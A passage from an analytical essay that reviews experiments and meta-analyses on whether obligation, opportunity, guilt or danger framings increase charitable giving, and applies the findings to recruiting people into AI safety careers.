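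The researchers also found that "Warm your heart" worked especially well on people who had not given in 2013. In the 2019 version, these people were 0.43 percentage points more likely to give than similar people in the control group, an increase of about a quarter. This would be the most relevant result for recruitment, but it may reflect differences between places that existed before the mailing. Subtracting 2013 donations cannot correct for those differences, because everyone in this group gave nothing that year. A generous town may produce more new donors every year, with or without a postcard. The same problem affects the finding that people who had never given before remained more likely to give in 2015, a year after receiving "Warm your heart".

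### Why a benefit to oneself is not quite an opportunity

"Warm your heart" resembles an opportunity framing because it presents giving as attractive to the giver and doesn't accuse anyone who declines. But "Make Alaska better for everyone" doesn't accuse anyone either. It describes a chance to improve other people's lives, which is much closer to what excited Karnofsky and Sotala than a warm heart is. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of invitation, and a better result for the first would not have shown that obligation framings work less well.

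The two postcards also separated the benefit to the donor from the benefit to others, which an opportunity message usually combines. *Warming up cool cooperators*, a study of messages to blood donors, distinguishes "warm glow" messages, which mention only the donor, from "impure altruism" messages, which mention both donor and recipient. Sotala's appeal is of the second kind, because he told readers that they could save lives and also find purpose and friends. A warm glow alone gives no reason to prefer an effective charity. In Alaska, the most popular recipient was Bean's Café, which feeds hungry and homeless people in Anchorage, but a donor could have felt the same warm glow from supporting an animal shelter.

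List and colleagues conclude that self-interest motivates giving more than concern for what charities achieve, but they suggest that, alternatively, people may have doubted their gift could do much to improve a whole state. An effective altruist's opportunity message is meant to overcome this doubt by telling the donor what her money will do, for instance that $3,500 can save a life. The weak response to a vague promise about Alaska is therefore poor evidence against such a specific message.

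The Alaskans who gave in 2014 pledged about $118 on average, out of money they had not yet received, while filling in a form they had to complete anyway. A career adviser who tells people that AI safety work would be rewarding also appeals to their own benefit. But someone who takes this advice may spend months retraining, and will find out whether the work is rewarding by doing it.

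## Two donation experiments on moral argument and moral demand

The 2017 survey gave each group a different story as well as a different framing, and both Alaskan postcards were invitations. Grodeck and Schoenegger (2022) avoided both problems in *Demanding the Morally Demanding* by giving every group the same facts, charity and small sum of money, and changing only a closing sentence about whether readers could, should or must give.

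### One argument, three endings

Grodeck and Schoenegger recruited 2,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly divided them into five groups. A control group read about the technicalities of British parliamentary procedure. The other four groups read a two-paragraph moral argument about global poverty and the ability of people in rich countries to help. For one of these groups the text ended there, while the remaining three read one more sentence, which contained one of these claims:

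- "you can do a lot of good if you give money to charities"
- "you should give money to charities"
- "you are morally obligated to give money to charities"

All three sentences named GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, and mentioned the minimal cost to the reader. Everyone had a £1 bonus and could keep it or give any part of it to GiveDirectly.

In a second experiment with 1,200 people, the researchers kept only the control text, the argument alone and the argument with "you are morally obligated". This time people read the argument on Giving What We Can's website. The researchers hoped this would feel more natural and make people less inclined to do what they thought the experimenters wanted.

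The argument raised the share of people who gave by 11 percentage points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, and the amount given by 51.7 and 42.9 per cent. If the groups were of equal size, both increases in the share giving are more than three standard errors. Adding that people could do a lot of good, that they should give or that they were obligated to give made no detectable difference compared with the argument alone.

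The "can" sentence is an opportunity framing without Karnofsky's excitement, and the "obligated" sentence is a plain obligation framing. This appears to be the closest any published experiment has come to a fair comparison of the two framings, and neither outperformed the other.

Grodeck and Schoenegger advise charities to use moral arguments but not morally demanding statements. Their results support using moral arguments better than they support avoiding demands. One of the two had expected demands to do no good and perhaps to backfire, but after the experiments thought a backfire somewhat less likely. A charity might still leave out a demand that raises no money, especially if it could annoy donors later, though the experiments did not measure this. A fundraiser who believes that giving is a duty could instead conclude that saying so does no obvious harm.

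### How large an effect could they have missed?

Grodeck and Schoenegger ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. They concluded that adding "you are morally obligated" changed the share of people giving by less than 10 per cent either way in the first experiment, and by less than 7.5 per cent in the second.

These figures are presumably percentage points. If half the people in each group of 500 gave, the standard error of the difference between two groups is 3.2 points. A standard equivalence test requires the observed difference, plus or minus 5.2 points, to fall within the margin, so an observed difference of up to 4.8 points would pass with a margin of 10. In the second experiment, with groups of 400, the observed difference could be no more than about 1.7 points.

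The margins are wide for a fundraiser's purposes. Neither experiment rules out that the demand gained or lost 7 donors in every hundred people, and a loss of that size would undo more than half of what the argument gained. Even if the sentence had no effect, a researcher would need nearly 11,000 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out differences of more than 2 percentage points.

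The only sign of a backfire came in the first experiment, where donors who had read that they were obligated to give donated somewhat less than donors who had read only the argument. The difference did not recur in the second experiment, and it would have been hard to interpret even if it had. Suppose that 60 of 100 people give an average of 50p after reading the argument, and that adding the demand leads six more to give 10p each. The average gift among donors falls from 50p to about 46p, although nobody has given less and the total has risen from £30 to £30.60.

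### What the extra sentence could not test

People who read the argument rated themselves as more obligated to give than the control group did, even when the text did not mention obligation. The groups who read the argument therefore differed less in how obligated they felt than the three endings suggest. Readers may also have barely noticed the ending, which was a single sentence after two paragraphs. Testing "you are morally obligated to give" without any argument would reveal more, but Grodeck and Schoenegger did not do this.

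The wording was also unusual, and two readers of the results thought that real appeals sound different. One expected someone making a demanding appeal to say "we" and to admit that the obligation is neither socially normal nor intuitive. The researchers had considered varying who makes the demand but could not afford to.

The experiments also combined a strong demand with a small request. Prolific's users typically earn £6 to £10 an hour, so the whole £1 bonus was worth six to ten minutes' work, and nobody told them they had to give all of it. Singer worried that people would give up on morality after learning that they owed most of what they had. Someone who reads that she must give part of £1 has little reason to despair. The results are compatible with Sachs's view that we should not be confident that demands repel people, but the experiments did not test it at the level of sacrifice he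 had in mind.

They carry over even less well to careers, because someone deciding whether to retrain has time to question the claim that she is obligated, discuss it with friends and resent it.

An average effect of zero can also mean that opposite reactions cancelled out. One reader of the results, who had grown up as an Orthodox Jew, found Singer's conclusion compelling but knew several people who had nearly given up on *The Life You Can Save* because of its talk of obligation. If a demand gains 10 donors per hundred among people like this reader and loses 10 per hundred in an equally large group of people like the friends, it has no overall effect, but the difference would still be useful to a recruiter who can tell the two groups apart. Grodeck and Schoenegger looked at religion, agreeableness, guilt, utilitarian views and feelings of being manipulated, and found no clear pattern. Some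 differences between men and women appeared in the first experiment but not in the second.

### Pledging 1 per cent or a tenth

The researchers also collected data on larger requests but left the data out of the paper. At the end of the study, people read a short description of Giving What We Can, which said that it "offers the opportunity to sign a pledge". The pledge was 1 per cent of income for some people and 10 per cent for others. Both groups therefore read an invitation, and only the size of the pledge differed.

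People in the 1 per cent group rated their chance of ever taking the pledge at 2.47 on average, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), compared with 2.0 in the 10 per cent group. This difference was far too large to be due to chance. The researchers also provided a link to more information, which 34 of 601 people in the 1 per cent group clicked (5.7 per cent), compared with 21 of 593 in the 10 per cent group (3.5 per cent).

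Grodeck and Schoenegger give the total as 1,094 people, but their groups of 601 and 593 add up to 1,194. The mistake is almost certainly in the total, because a chi-squared test on 34 of 601 and 21 of 593 gives their reported p-value of 0.081, while removing a hundred people from either group gives a very different value. This p-value means that if the size of the pledge did not matter, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the smaller pledge's advantage runs from just below zero to 4.5 percentage points.

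The larger request could raise more money even though fewer people click. Suppose that everyone earns £30,000 and that everyone who clicks takes the pledge and keeps it. Of every 1,000 people invited to pledge 1 per cent, 57 would give £300 a year each, or about £17,000 in total. Of every 1,000 invited to pledge 10 per cent, 35 would give £3,000 a year each, or £105,000 in total, about six times as much.

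But people who click on a link are mostly curious, and both groups had on average rated themselves unlikely ever to pledge. It is much easier to go from curiosity to giving £300 a year than to giving £3,000. The larger request would still raise more as long as those who clicked on it were at least 16 per cent as likely to pledge as those who clicked on the smaller one. If one in ten of those who clicked on the 1 per cent pledge took it, the 10 per cent pledge would need only about one in 63. Even following up all 21 people could not have shown whether the true rate was above or below that.

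If MacAskill is right that people who would agree to 1 per cent are probably giving that much already, the small pledge adds even less than £17,000. But some people might start with a small pledge and raise it later. On Giving What We Can's website, featuring 10 per cent had produced more clicks than featuring 1 per cent, the reverse of the pattern in this study. Visitors to that page had come to read about pledging, while the people in this study were strangers doing paid tasks, so a recruiter might reasonably ask the two audiences for different amounts.

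### Does the pond argument work through duty?

Lindauer and colleagues, including Singer himself, compared a version of the pond argument with an emotional appeal of the kind charities usually prefer. The group given the argument read that almost everyone would save a child drowning nearby, that most people think all lives matter equally, and that we neglect faraway children because we evolved in small groups that distrusted outsiders. The group given the emotional appeal read about Aisha, a child in Chad whom donations had helped, and saw a picture. Two more groups read both appeals, in different orders, and a control group read neither.

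The researchers recruited 1,260 American adults and analysed the 975 who passed checks on attention and speed. Each had a chance of winning $100 and said how much of it they would give to one of GiveWell's top charities working on global poverty.

| Appeal | Average promise out of $100 | Share promising anything |
|---|---|---|
| None | $35.66 | 80.6% |
| Pond argument | $41.83 | 83.8% |
| Aisha | $45.51 | 86.5% |
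| Aisha, then argument | $43.94 | 86.7% |
| Argument, then Aisha | $47.40 | 83.4% |

Earlier research had found that adding statistics to a story about a child reduced donations, but adding a philosophical argument did not reduce them here. Lindauer and colleagues had predicted that the story followed by the argument would do best, but it did not.

The evidence for the argument is weaker than in Grodeck and Schoenegger's experiments. The gain of about $6 has a p-value of 0.036 on a one-tailed test, which is used to test only for a gain. The researchers had announced in advance that they expected a gain, which is some justification for using that test. On the more usual two-tailed test, the p-value is about 0.07, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of about 60 cents to a gain of about $13. The gap between Aisha and the argument was not significant either, but the data are compatible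 with an advantage of $10 for Aisha. Participants also had little money at stake, since promising half of the $100 cost about four cents on average if one person in the study won it.

Lindauer and colleagues take their result as evidence that thinking about giving as a duty of assistance motivates people to give. But in their argument they only asked whether we ought to spend part of our spare cash on helping very poor children, without telling readers that they were obligated. Reading the argument also didn't make people noticeably more likely to accept a duty. Average agreement with the statement "I have a moral responsibility to help children in severe poverty" was 3.34 after the argument, 3.28 with no appeal and 3.15 after Aisha's story, and these differences could be due to chance.

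People who agreed more strongly with that statement promised more money. The correlation was 0.40, higher than for sympathy, closeness or the belief that one can make a difference. But if the argument did not strengthen the sense of responsibility, this correlation probably reflects differences between people that existed before they read it. Grodeck and Schoenegger, by contrast, found that their argument made people feel more obligated. The results may differ because everyone in the earlier study, including the control group, had read a request to help poor children before rating their responsibility.

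Other researchers struggled to find an argument that raised donations. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) reports four experiments that compared philosophical arguments with a story about a child whose life donations had improved. Schwitzgebel recalled in Nautilus that people who read such stories gave much more than people who read part of a school physics textbook, but that arguments for giving as a good or a duty never had this effect. He and his colleagues wondered whether they were just bad at writing arguments, so they held a contest.

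The contest drew 90 entries. Lindauer and Singer won with an argument that $25 can save a child in a developing country from going blind from trachoma. It then asked readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight. Schwitzgebel, Kirstan Brodie, Jason Nemirow and Fiery Cushman later tested contest arguments in *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*. In a study of 2,161 people, those who read one of five arguments donated about $1 more than those who read a control text. The researchers had chosen the five as especially promising, so the result shows that good arguments can raise donations and is compatible with the earlier finding that many arguments do not. A recruiter's choice of argument may therefore matter more than whether its last line uses "can" or "must".

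### Guilt as a means of persuasion

Aisha's story might work through pity, guilt or both. Guilt has its own research literature, which bears only indirectly on statements of duty.

Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, combined 26 studies with 7,512 participants, each comparing a guilt appeal with a neutral message. The average effect was g = 0.19, where g is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a guilt appeal would score higher than about 58 per cent of those who saw a neutral message. The effect on actual behaviour was similar, at 0.16, but the effect on guilt itself was larger, at 0.46.

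Appeals that blamed the reader for the harm did worse than appeals that only described the suffering. Peng and colleagues report an average effect of 0.08 with blame and 0.36 without. These averages come from different studies, which also differed in topic and method. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the appeals, the gap was 0.28 but no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

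This finding is less damaging to Singer than it may appear. Buckland, Lindauer and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Motivational Strength of Positive and Negative Duty Arguments*, distinguish two arguments that affluent people have duties to the global poor. Singer's rests on a duty to help, whereas the philosopher Thomas Pogge's rests on a duty not to interfere with others. The passer-by in Singer's example is not to blame for the child being in the pond, but a fundraiser who told readers that their governments and purchases keep people poor would be assigning the kind of blame that seems to weaken guilt appeals. Peng and colleagues suggest that an appeal can work without blame by arousing "existential guilt", which people feel about inequalities they did not cause. Singer's readers might well feel this guilt.

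Recommending something people could do about the harm also seemed to help. The average effect was 0.22 for appeals with a recommendation and −0.20 for those without, though only three studies lacked one. Appeals that told a story had a larger average effect (0.32) than those that did not (0.15).

The effect of guilt may not last. It averaged 0.21 when researchers measured it immediately, 0.13 within a week, and −0.03 after more than a week, though the last figure comes from a single study. Standard statistical checks showed no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. But published studies averaged 0.22, while the four unpublished ones averaged 0.01, which is a reason to suspect that 0.19 is too high.

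### Does pressure backfire?

Peng and colleagues excluded studies that compared only stronger and weaker guilt, so their average cannot show whether strong guilt backfires. They cite a 2000 analysis by Daniel O'Keefe in which more explicit guilt appeals were less persuasive, but it covered only five studies. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), a meta-analysis by Turner and Rains, found no such pattern across 26 studies. More intense appeals made people feel guiltier, but the amount of guilt they caused was unrelated to how well they persuaded. Turner and Rains tested for both a linear relationship and a curved one, which would have appeared if moderate guilt persuaded people and strong guilt repelled them. Across the eight studies that measured anger, guilt appeals did make people angry.

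A person angered by an appeal may still give £1, but she might not come to a second meeting. Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result* describes anger, rationalisation and distancing as defences against guilt. It quotes the persuasion researcher Robin Nabi, who recommends saying that "we" need to act, rather than "you", so that the listener is not cast as the villain. One of Grodeck and Schoenegger's readers expected demanding appeals to use the same word.

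Two recent meta-analyses cover moral messages about recycling and vaccination as well as giving. The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026) reports that Sylvia Xu and colleagues found that moral appeals have a small positive effect on behaviour. Appeals worked better when they stressed what is wrong with failing to act, and when they mentioned that most other people already do the right thing. Assertive language made them less effective. "You are morally obligated to give" implies that refusal is wrong, but it also sounds assertive. The two effects could have cancelled out in Grodeck and Schoenegger's experiments, though nobody has tested this.

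Xu and colleagues found no condition in which moral appeals had a negative effect. In *Forced to face the truth*, Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 400 studies and put the average effect at 0.24, but reported significant backfiring in 12 per cent of studies. These findings are compatible, because a type of message can work on average and still fail badly in some places. If "significant" has its usual statistical meaning, messages with no effect would appear to backfire significantly by chance in only about 2.5 per cent of studies.

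Frohly and colleagues found that information about consequences worked especially well, while messages about what people ought to do were more likely to backfire. Grodeck and Schoenegger's results fit the first finding, since most of what they told people was about poverty and how to reduce it. Whether messages about what people ought to do backfire may depend on the audience. *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026) found that an appeal to animal welfare made people more willing to buy meat alternatives only if they were less attached to meat, and backfired among others.

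### "You don't have to change what you eat"

Advocates for farmed animals ask people to change their diet, which many find very hard. FarmKind, which promotes donations to animal charities, wanted to know whether it should begin by telling people that they don't have to. The research group Rethink Priorities tested the idea on about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025.

A third of the participants read that giving even a small amount to the best animal charities is one of the most powerful ways to end the cruelty of factory farming. Another third read a similar message that began by saying they did not have to change what they ate, and that a donation could do as much good as going fully plant-based. The rest read no message. Neither message presented giving as a duty, so the experiment compared two invitations to donate, one of which also released people from a separate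 demand to change their diet.

People found the plain invitation slightly more compelling than the message telling them they need not change their diet, by about 0.15 standard deviations. They may have disliked paying to help animals while continuing to eat them, or doubted that a small donation could match a change of diet. As FarmKind expected, people rated changing their diet as harder than donating $25 a month, but neither message reliably changed these ratings. Telling people they need not change their diet did not make them less interested in doing so, which could reassure FarmKind.

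Both messages made donating seem more effective and raised interest in donating very slightly. At the end, Rethink Priorities offered everyone a link to information about giving to the best charities working on factory farming, but neither message reliably increased the number who wanted it. With nearly 1,900 people per group, the survey would probably have detected an increase of 4 percentage points if about a fifth of people normally wanted the link.

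Rethink Priorities does not conclude that messages are irrelevant to donations. It deliberately made the offer unpersuasive to avoid pressing people into unpaid work, and some respondents may have expected spam. A real campaign would use pictures and a direct request, and could choose people already thinking of giving. But in this survey, people who said they were a little more interested were no more likely to ask for a link, which is a reason to be cautious about the interest ratings in the 2017 survey.

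## Recruiting people to AI safety work

In the donation experiments, readers saw a closing sentence saying that they could, should or must give. A newcomer to AI safety may feel obligated to help even when nobody has said they must. *Moral obligation and moral opportunity* opens with an imagined conversation at a social event, where a newcomer called Bob asks Alice what she does. She says she works on preventing human extinction from advanced AI, and offers to explain why she thinks it is important. Bob becomes nervous. He already finds the argument sensible, but everyone there seems to do more important work than he does, and he feels "a sort of moral obligation" to help without knowing where to start. Alice is puzzled, because nobody forced her into the job and she could have chosen music or programming.

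Bob feels obligated even though Alice has only described her work. Grodeck and Schoenegger's readers reacted a little like him. An argument about poverty made them feel more obligated even when the text did not mention obligation. A recruiter who wants to present AI safety as an opportunity may therefore have to do more than avoid the word "should". Alice tells Bob outright that he may decline. She compares the work to picking up $5 from the ground or applying to a cool conference, which are good things to do that he is "socially and emotionally allowed" to pass up.

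The comparison is reassuring, but it leaves out who bears the loss, which Singer would care about most. Someone who walks past $5 bears the loss himself, but if Bob could help to prevent a catastrophe and doesn't, other people bear most of it.

### Where a group puts its zero

The post author compares an altruist, a gardener and a murderer. The obligation framing puts the emotional zero at the altruist, and the opportunity framing puts it at the gardener. A group could also put its zero between the gardener and the altruist, which would create a milder duty that people could satisfy by doing some good without devoting their lives to it. A zero between the murderer and the gardener would leave room for people who occasionally do a little less good than usual. The author rejects a zero so low that even murder earns a positive score, or so high that nothing anybody does is good enough. The author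 distinguishes an obligation culture from an opportunity culture by asking whether an ordinary member of society is "okay". In the author's preferred community, people are friends with the gardener but praise a large donation to an effective charity more than her new daffodils.

The choice of zero may also affect whether Bob stays in the group. Suppose its members rate his ordinary life at −10, while his other friends rate it at 0. If he isn't ready to change jobs, he can avoid the low rating by leaving the group and spending time with his other friends. If the group also rates his life at 0, he doesn't have that reason to leave, and he may still be around when a suitable course comes up.

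*The Economic Perspective On Moral Standards* (2018) compares the standard for being a good person to a price. If the price is too low, the seller loses money that people would have paid, and if it is too high, nobody buys. The essay's author once believed in an obligation so large that anyone who gave more would still be a bad person for not giving even more. Since no donation could change that, the author kept giving the same small amount, and later met a group whose members had all agreed to give 10 per cent. In the zero-point model, the unlimited obligation puts zero out of reach, while the group's standard puts it above the gardener but within reach. An achievable duty might work better than an unlimited one for people like this author, but a recruiter would need an equally definite request for people who may want to work on AI.

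### Is the opportunity a duty under another name?

Bob suspects that Alice is playing a trick on him, and so did the reader who compared moral opportunities to homework. The reader's full argument has four steps:

1. Newcomers want the group to see them as good people.
2. The group sees people as good if they take up the "opportunity", but not if they decline it.
3. Rewarding only one kind of act comes to the same thing as punishing every other kind.
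4. If people have to do something to avoid a punishment, it is an obligation, whatever the group calls it.

To support the second step, the reader imagined Bob asking what he must do for the group to see him as a good person. Its members could say they don't think of people as good or bad, which hardly anyone would believe. They could say he is good as long as he avoids certain wrongs, which would leave him free to do almost anything else. Or they could say he is good only if he does the important work. The reader thought this last answer was the true one, and that people talk about moral opportunities because they don't want to admit it.

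The author replied that rewards are not restrictions. If you get a cookie for doing the dishes and nothing for skipping them, you can skip them and still live in the house, and somebody else does them and gets the cookie. The author accepted that rewarding an act and punishing its absence restrict people equally, but thought that rewards show more precisely what a group values and are less hostile to bystanders. In the dialogue, Alice also says she thinks well of anyone who has not done something definitely wrong.

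The second step of the objection is too strong as a claim about groups in general. Most people admire a volunteer firefighter without thinking worse of neighbours who never volunteered, so they can see someone as neither a hero nor a failure. But that is harder in a group where most people are seen as heroes. An accountant doesn't stand out in a town with a dozen volunteer firefighters, but would at a party where nine in ten guests work on AI safety. Bob's first complaint was about how his work compared with everyone else's.

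The reader allowed one way out, which was for a group to treat AI safety as most of us treat making money: we may cheer on a friend who has the chance, but we don't think less of one who passes it up. The reader doubted that a community could do this if its members had come together because they believed the work was morally right.

The last step confuses social pressure with moral requirement. A golf club can make a member feel he has to play in the annual tournament, even though skipping it wouldn't be wrong. Even if the rest of the argument succeeds, it shows only that Bob would lose some esteem by declining, not that declining would be wrong. That loss is still enough to embarrass a recruiter who has promised him a free choice.

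The author described how a group could treat the work as optional, and the reader explained why calling the work an "opportunity" will not make a group treat it that way. Neither gave evidence about how real groups treat people who decline. A local group could collect such evidence by recording how many newcomers who say they are staying in their jobs return the next month.

*The Moral Gadfly's Double-Bind* makes a more modest case for the opportunity framing. Its author expects a welcoming attitude to make audiences as receptive as they are likely to be, but accepts that some people will still feel "prickly or threatened". On this view, trying to improve a moral culture unavoidably annoys people who benefit from the way things are.

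### Can a utilitarian say that helping is optional?

The reader who called the opportunity a trick also argued that Alice's friends were in no position to offer Bob a choice. The reader wrote that most of them are utilitarians, and that utilitarianism has no category of acts that are good but not required. Its standard form holds that an act is wrong if another available act would have better consequences. If Alice would do more good in AI safety than in music, it would be wrong for her to choose music. The reader concluded that a utilitarian who tells Bob he need not do the most good must be a hypocrite, a liar or confused.

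This is true of the standard form of utilitarianism, but some utilitarians care much more about which acts are better than about which are wrong. *in defence of moral laxity* (2024) quotes the philosopher Richard Chappell, who recommends devoting at least a tenth of our efforts or resources to doing as much good as possible. Whether this is obligatory or supererogatory, he adds, "doesn't much interest me". He thinks it unfortunate that philosophers have traditionally made the boundary between permissible and impermissible acts central to ethics.

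A recruiter who thinks this way can tell Bob that AI safety work would be far better than gardening. But if she draws no line between permitted and forbidden acts, she can't honestly tell him that morality permits gardening. Alice's remark that he is "socially and emotionally allowed" to decline is consistent with that view, but she contradicts it when she calls it "morally okay" that a friend does little except watch television and play video games.

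Another reader agreed that the opportunity framing was probably better for mental health and social life, but asked whether it was right "as a matter of actual morality", and whether the drowning child argument applies to AI. Changing how Bob feels about his score cannot settle either question. The argument fits AI less well than malaria because it depends on the listener being able to prevent the harm. A donor can be fairly confident of what bed nets do, but a new AI safety researcher may work for years on a method that turns out not to help.

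### What recruiters say now

Recruiters seldom rely on one appeal. 80,000 Hours, which shifted its focus towards AI in early 2025, tells readers who want to have a positive impact that their career is "overwhelmingly likely to be your best opportunity to do it". In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it wanted to help more people "take advantage of this window". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) In its current strategy (2026), it explains that laws, norms and institutions around AI are still forming, so people "have an opportunity to shape them".

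The same strategy also warns that advanced AI could lead to "humanity going extinct". 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* reports that some leading researchers see a 60 per cent chance of AI systems beginning to automate AI research by the end of 2028. If they are right, the window for influencing the future "could be closing fast". The next paragraph begins "Fortunately, there are lots of ways" to help. Soares objected to presenting a bomb as wonderful news, but this article tells readers how bad the situation may be before turning cheerful.

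Outright statements of duty are much harder to find. 80,000 Hours calls improving the prospects of future generations "among the most morally important things we can do", which leaves open whether anyone must do it, much like the wording Ngo proposed for effective altruism. It also wants everyone with "the privilege to have options in their career" to ask which global problems are most pressing and how to tackle them. This comes closer to a duty, though only a duty to think about these questions. The word "privilege" may also annoy some readers, as "privileged" may have in Giving What We Can's survey of its members.

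80,000 Hours also reassures readers that many people are not in a position to spend time on social impact, "and that's fine". This excuses people who cannot help, but Bob probably could, and he worries about what people will think of him if he would rather not. For readers who are in a position to help, the page says only that 80,000 Hours hopes to assist them.

The School for Moral Ambition, which the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman founded with four others, explicitly rejects guilt. It attributes its members' drive to "sheer enthusiasm" in *our 7 founding principles* and calls its university fellowship "an invitation to choose a different path" in *Start Solving The World's Biggest Problems*. Yet it also promises to help people leave "empty jobs". Ainsworth (2024) reports in *how do we get talented people out of a bullshit job* that the School put up billboards in the Dutch financial district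 that read "If you're so talented, why do you work here?"

The billboard implies that bankers need to justify their work, though it doesn't tell them they must leave. Its question also flatters them by assuming they are talented. A banker who resigned after seeing it might have felt ashamed, complimented or both, so even a successful billboard would not show that reproach works.

The School for Moral Ambition began with tobacco and factory farming and has since added AI. The School's *A movement of ambitious idealists* warns that whoever owns the computing power behind AI "gets to write the rules the rest of us live by". The danger it appeals to is being subject to other people's rules, which a reader may find easier to imagine than extinction.

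The School reports more than 25,000 people in its free community and 92 fellows supported, or one fellow for about every 270 members. It selects and pays its fellows, so the number of places limits the number of fellows, however well the School words its invitation. Jobs in AI safety are also competitive. Some organisations advertise a desperate need for people and then reject many applicants, and those who took the advertisement literally can feel misled. The message "Your help would be valuable if you can get one of these jobs" is less stirring but more accurate for most applicants.

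### Danger to everyone, including the listener

The passer-by in Singer's example is safe, but a recruiter for AI safety can tell listeners that they and everyone they love are in danger too. This appeal does not depend on listeners' generosity towards strangers, and it need not make them feel accused or excited.

Some recruiters want to lead with the danger and put less emphasis on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a leading moral priority. Someone who believes AI could kill her children does not need a theory about strangers or future generations to want to prevent it. She may dislike effective altruism's calculations, or find them too philosophical, and still be an excellent engineer or civil servant. Leading with the danger is also more candid if the recruiter hopes she will work on AI. A student who joins a group to discuss malaria charities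 and finds its organisers mainly want her to study machine learning may feel they should have told her earlier.

Self-interest gives a potential recruit little reason to change careers. Suppose her working life would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 800 lives on average. But her own chance of survival, and each of her children's, would rise by only one in ten million. Almost all the benefit would go to people she will never meet. Danger to herself may get her attention, but she needs some other motive to retrain.

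An appeal to shared danger can use either the obligation or the opportunity framing. A recruiter could argue that everyone at risk should do a fair share, as Todd's phrase "doing my part" suggests, or that the recruit has a rare chance to help protect everyone. An experiment would therefore have to vary the appeal to shared danger separately from whether the message presents helping as a duty or an opportunity.

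Supporters of leading with danger concede that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risks (threats of extinction or something comparably bad) came through effective altruism. In 2022 they could point to relatively few people who had joined because of the danger alone, though this was already changing by 2023. This is weak evidence that appealing to altruism works better than warning of danger. If nine in ten invitations mention effective altruism, about nine in ten recruits will have come through it even if both messages work equally well.

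A better reason to keep teaching the principles is that priorities change. If a movement had recruited only for one problem in the early 2010s and stopped explaining how it chose that problem, it might have taken much longer to notice AI. 80,000 Hours tries to do some recruiting for a specific problem and some teaching of the principles. It considers itself part of the effective altruism ecosystem but aims for a much wider audience, and it says its focus would change if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

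Fear could also lead people to do things that recruiters never intended. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack. One case is very weak evidence of how often warnings of extinction lead to violence, and Transformer notes that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might have feared.

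The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* acknowledges that the subject can feel morbid. It advises people to begin with values they share with the listener, speak plainly and personally, and keep the conversation constructive.

### Which dangers move the public?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages about AI risks, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The study was a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State. Each of 1,063 people in the United States answered 15 questions in October 2025. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

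Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk scored lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk scored poorly because reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

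The test compared six subjects rather than duty and opportunity framings, and a message on any of the six could use either one. Its comparison of subjects also has limits that matter to recruiters.

Because people had to pick a best and a worst message, the scores are relative. Existential risk could come last whether all 18 messages persuaded people or none did. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could shift its average. A message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real lowered the average for mental health, while people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

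Age also makes a difference. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. 80,000 Hours aims at people aged 18 to 45, and its website is mostly for the younger end of that range.

A recruiter needs a different kind of message from a campaigner. Suppose one message persuades 1 person in 1,000 to retrain and bores the other 999, while another mildly pleases everyone and changes nobody's career. The second would be more popular, but the first would fill more jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that people already in AI safety are unusual in having been able to respond to "early warnings of mortal danger". Their result is a good reason not to open a petition drive with extinction, but a much weaker reason to leave it out of an advertisement for a research course.

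Supporters of more concrete messages also point to turnout. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest, and the petitioners were objecting to a building near their homes. The post also reports that, according to the Seismic Foundation, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, describe that concern as steady at around 60 per cent across various polls, so the fall is doubtful.

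Warnings of extinction can change the minds of people who come to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that combined a talk with a two-sided conversation. Attendees' median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development goes unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Those who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most, and afterwards 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already worried, and the survey measured beliefs, which may not lead people to change jobs.

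### What drew people into the field

80,000 Hours traces its origin to a lecture in February 2011, after which several people in the audience decided to change their career plans completely. It has since advised more than 7,500 people individually, and over 3,000 people have told it that they significantly changed their plans because of its work. The donation experiments could not measure career decisions like these. But the figure of 3,000 covers many causes besides AI, relies on people's own judgement of what influenced them, and does not distinguish between people moved by duty, opportunity and danger.

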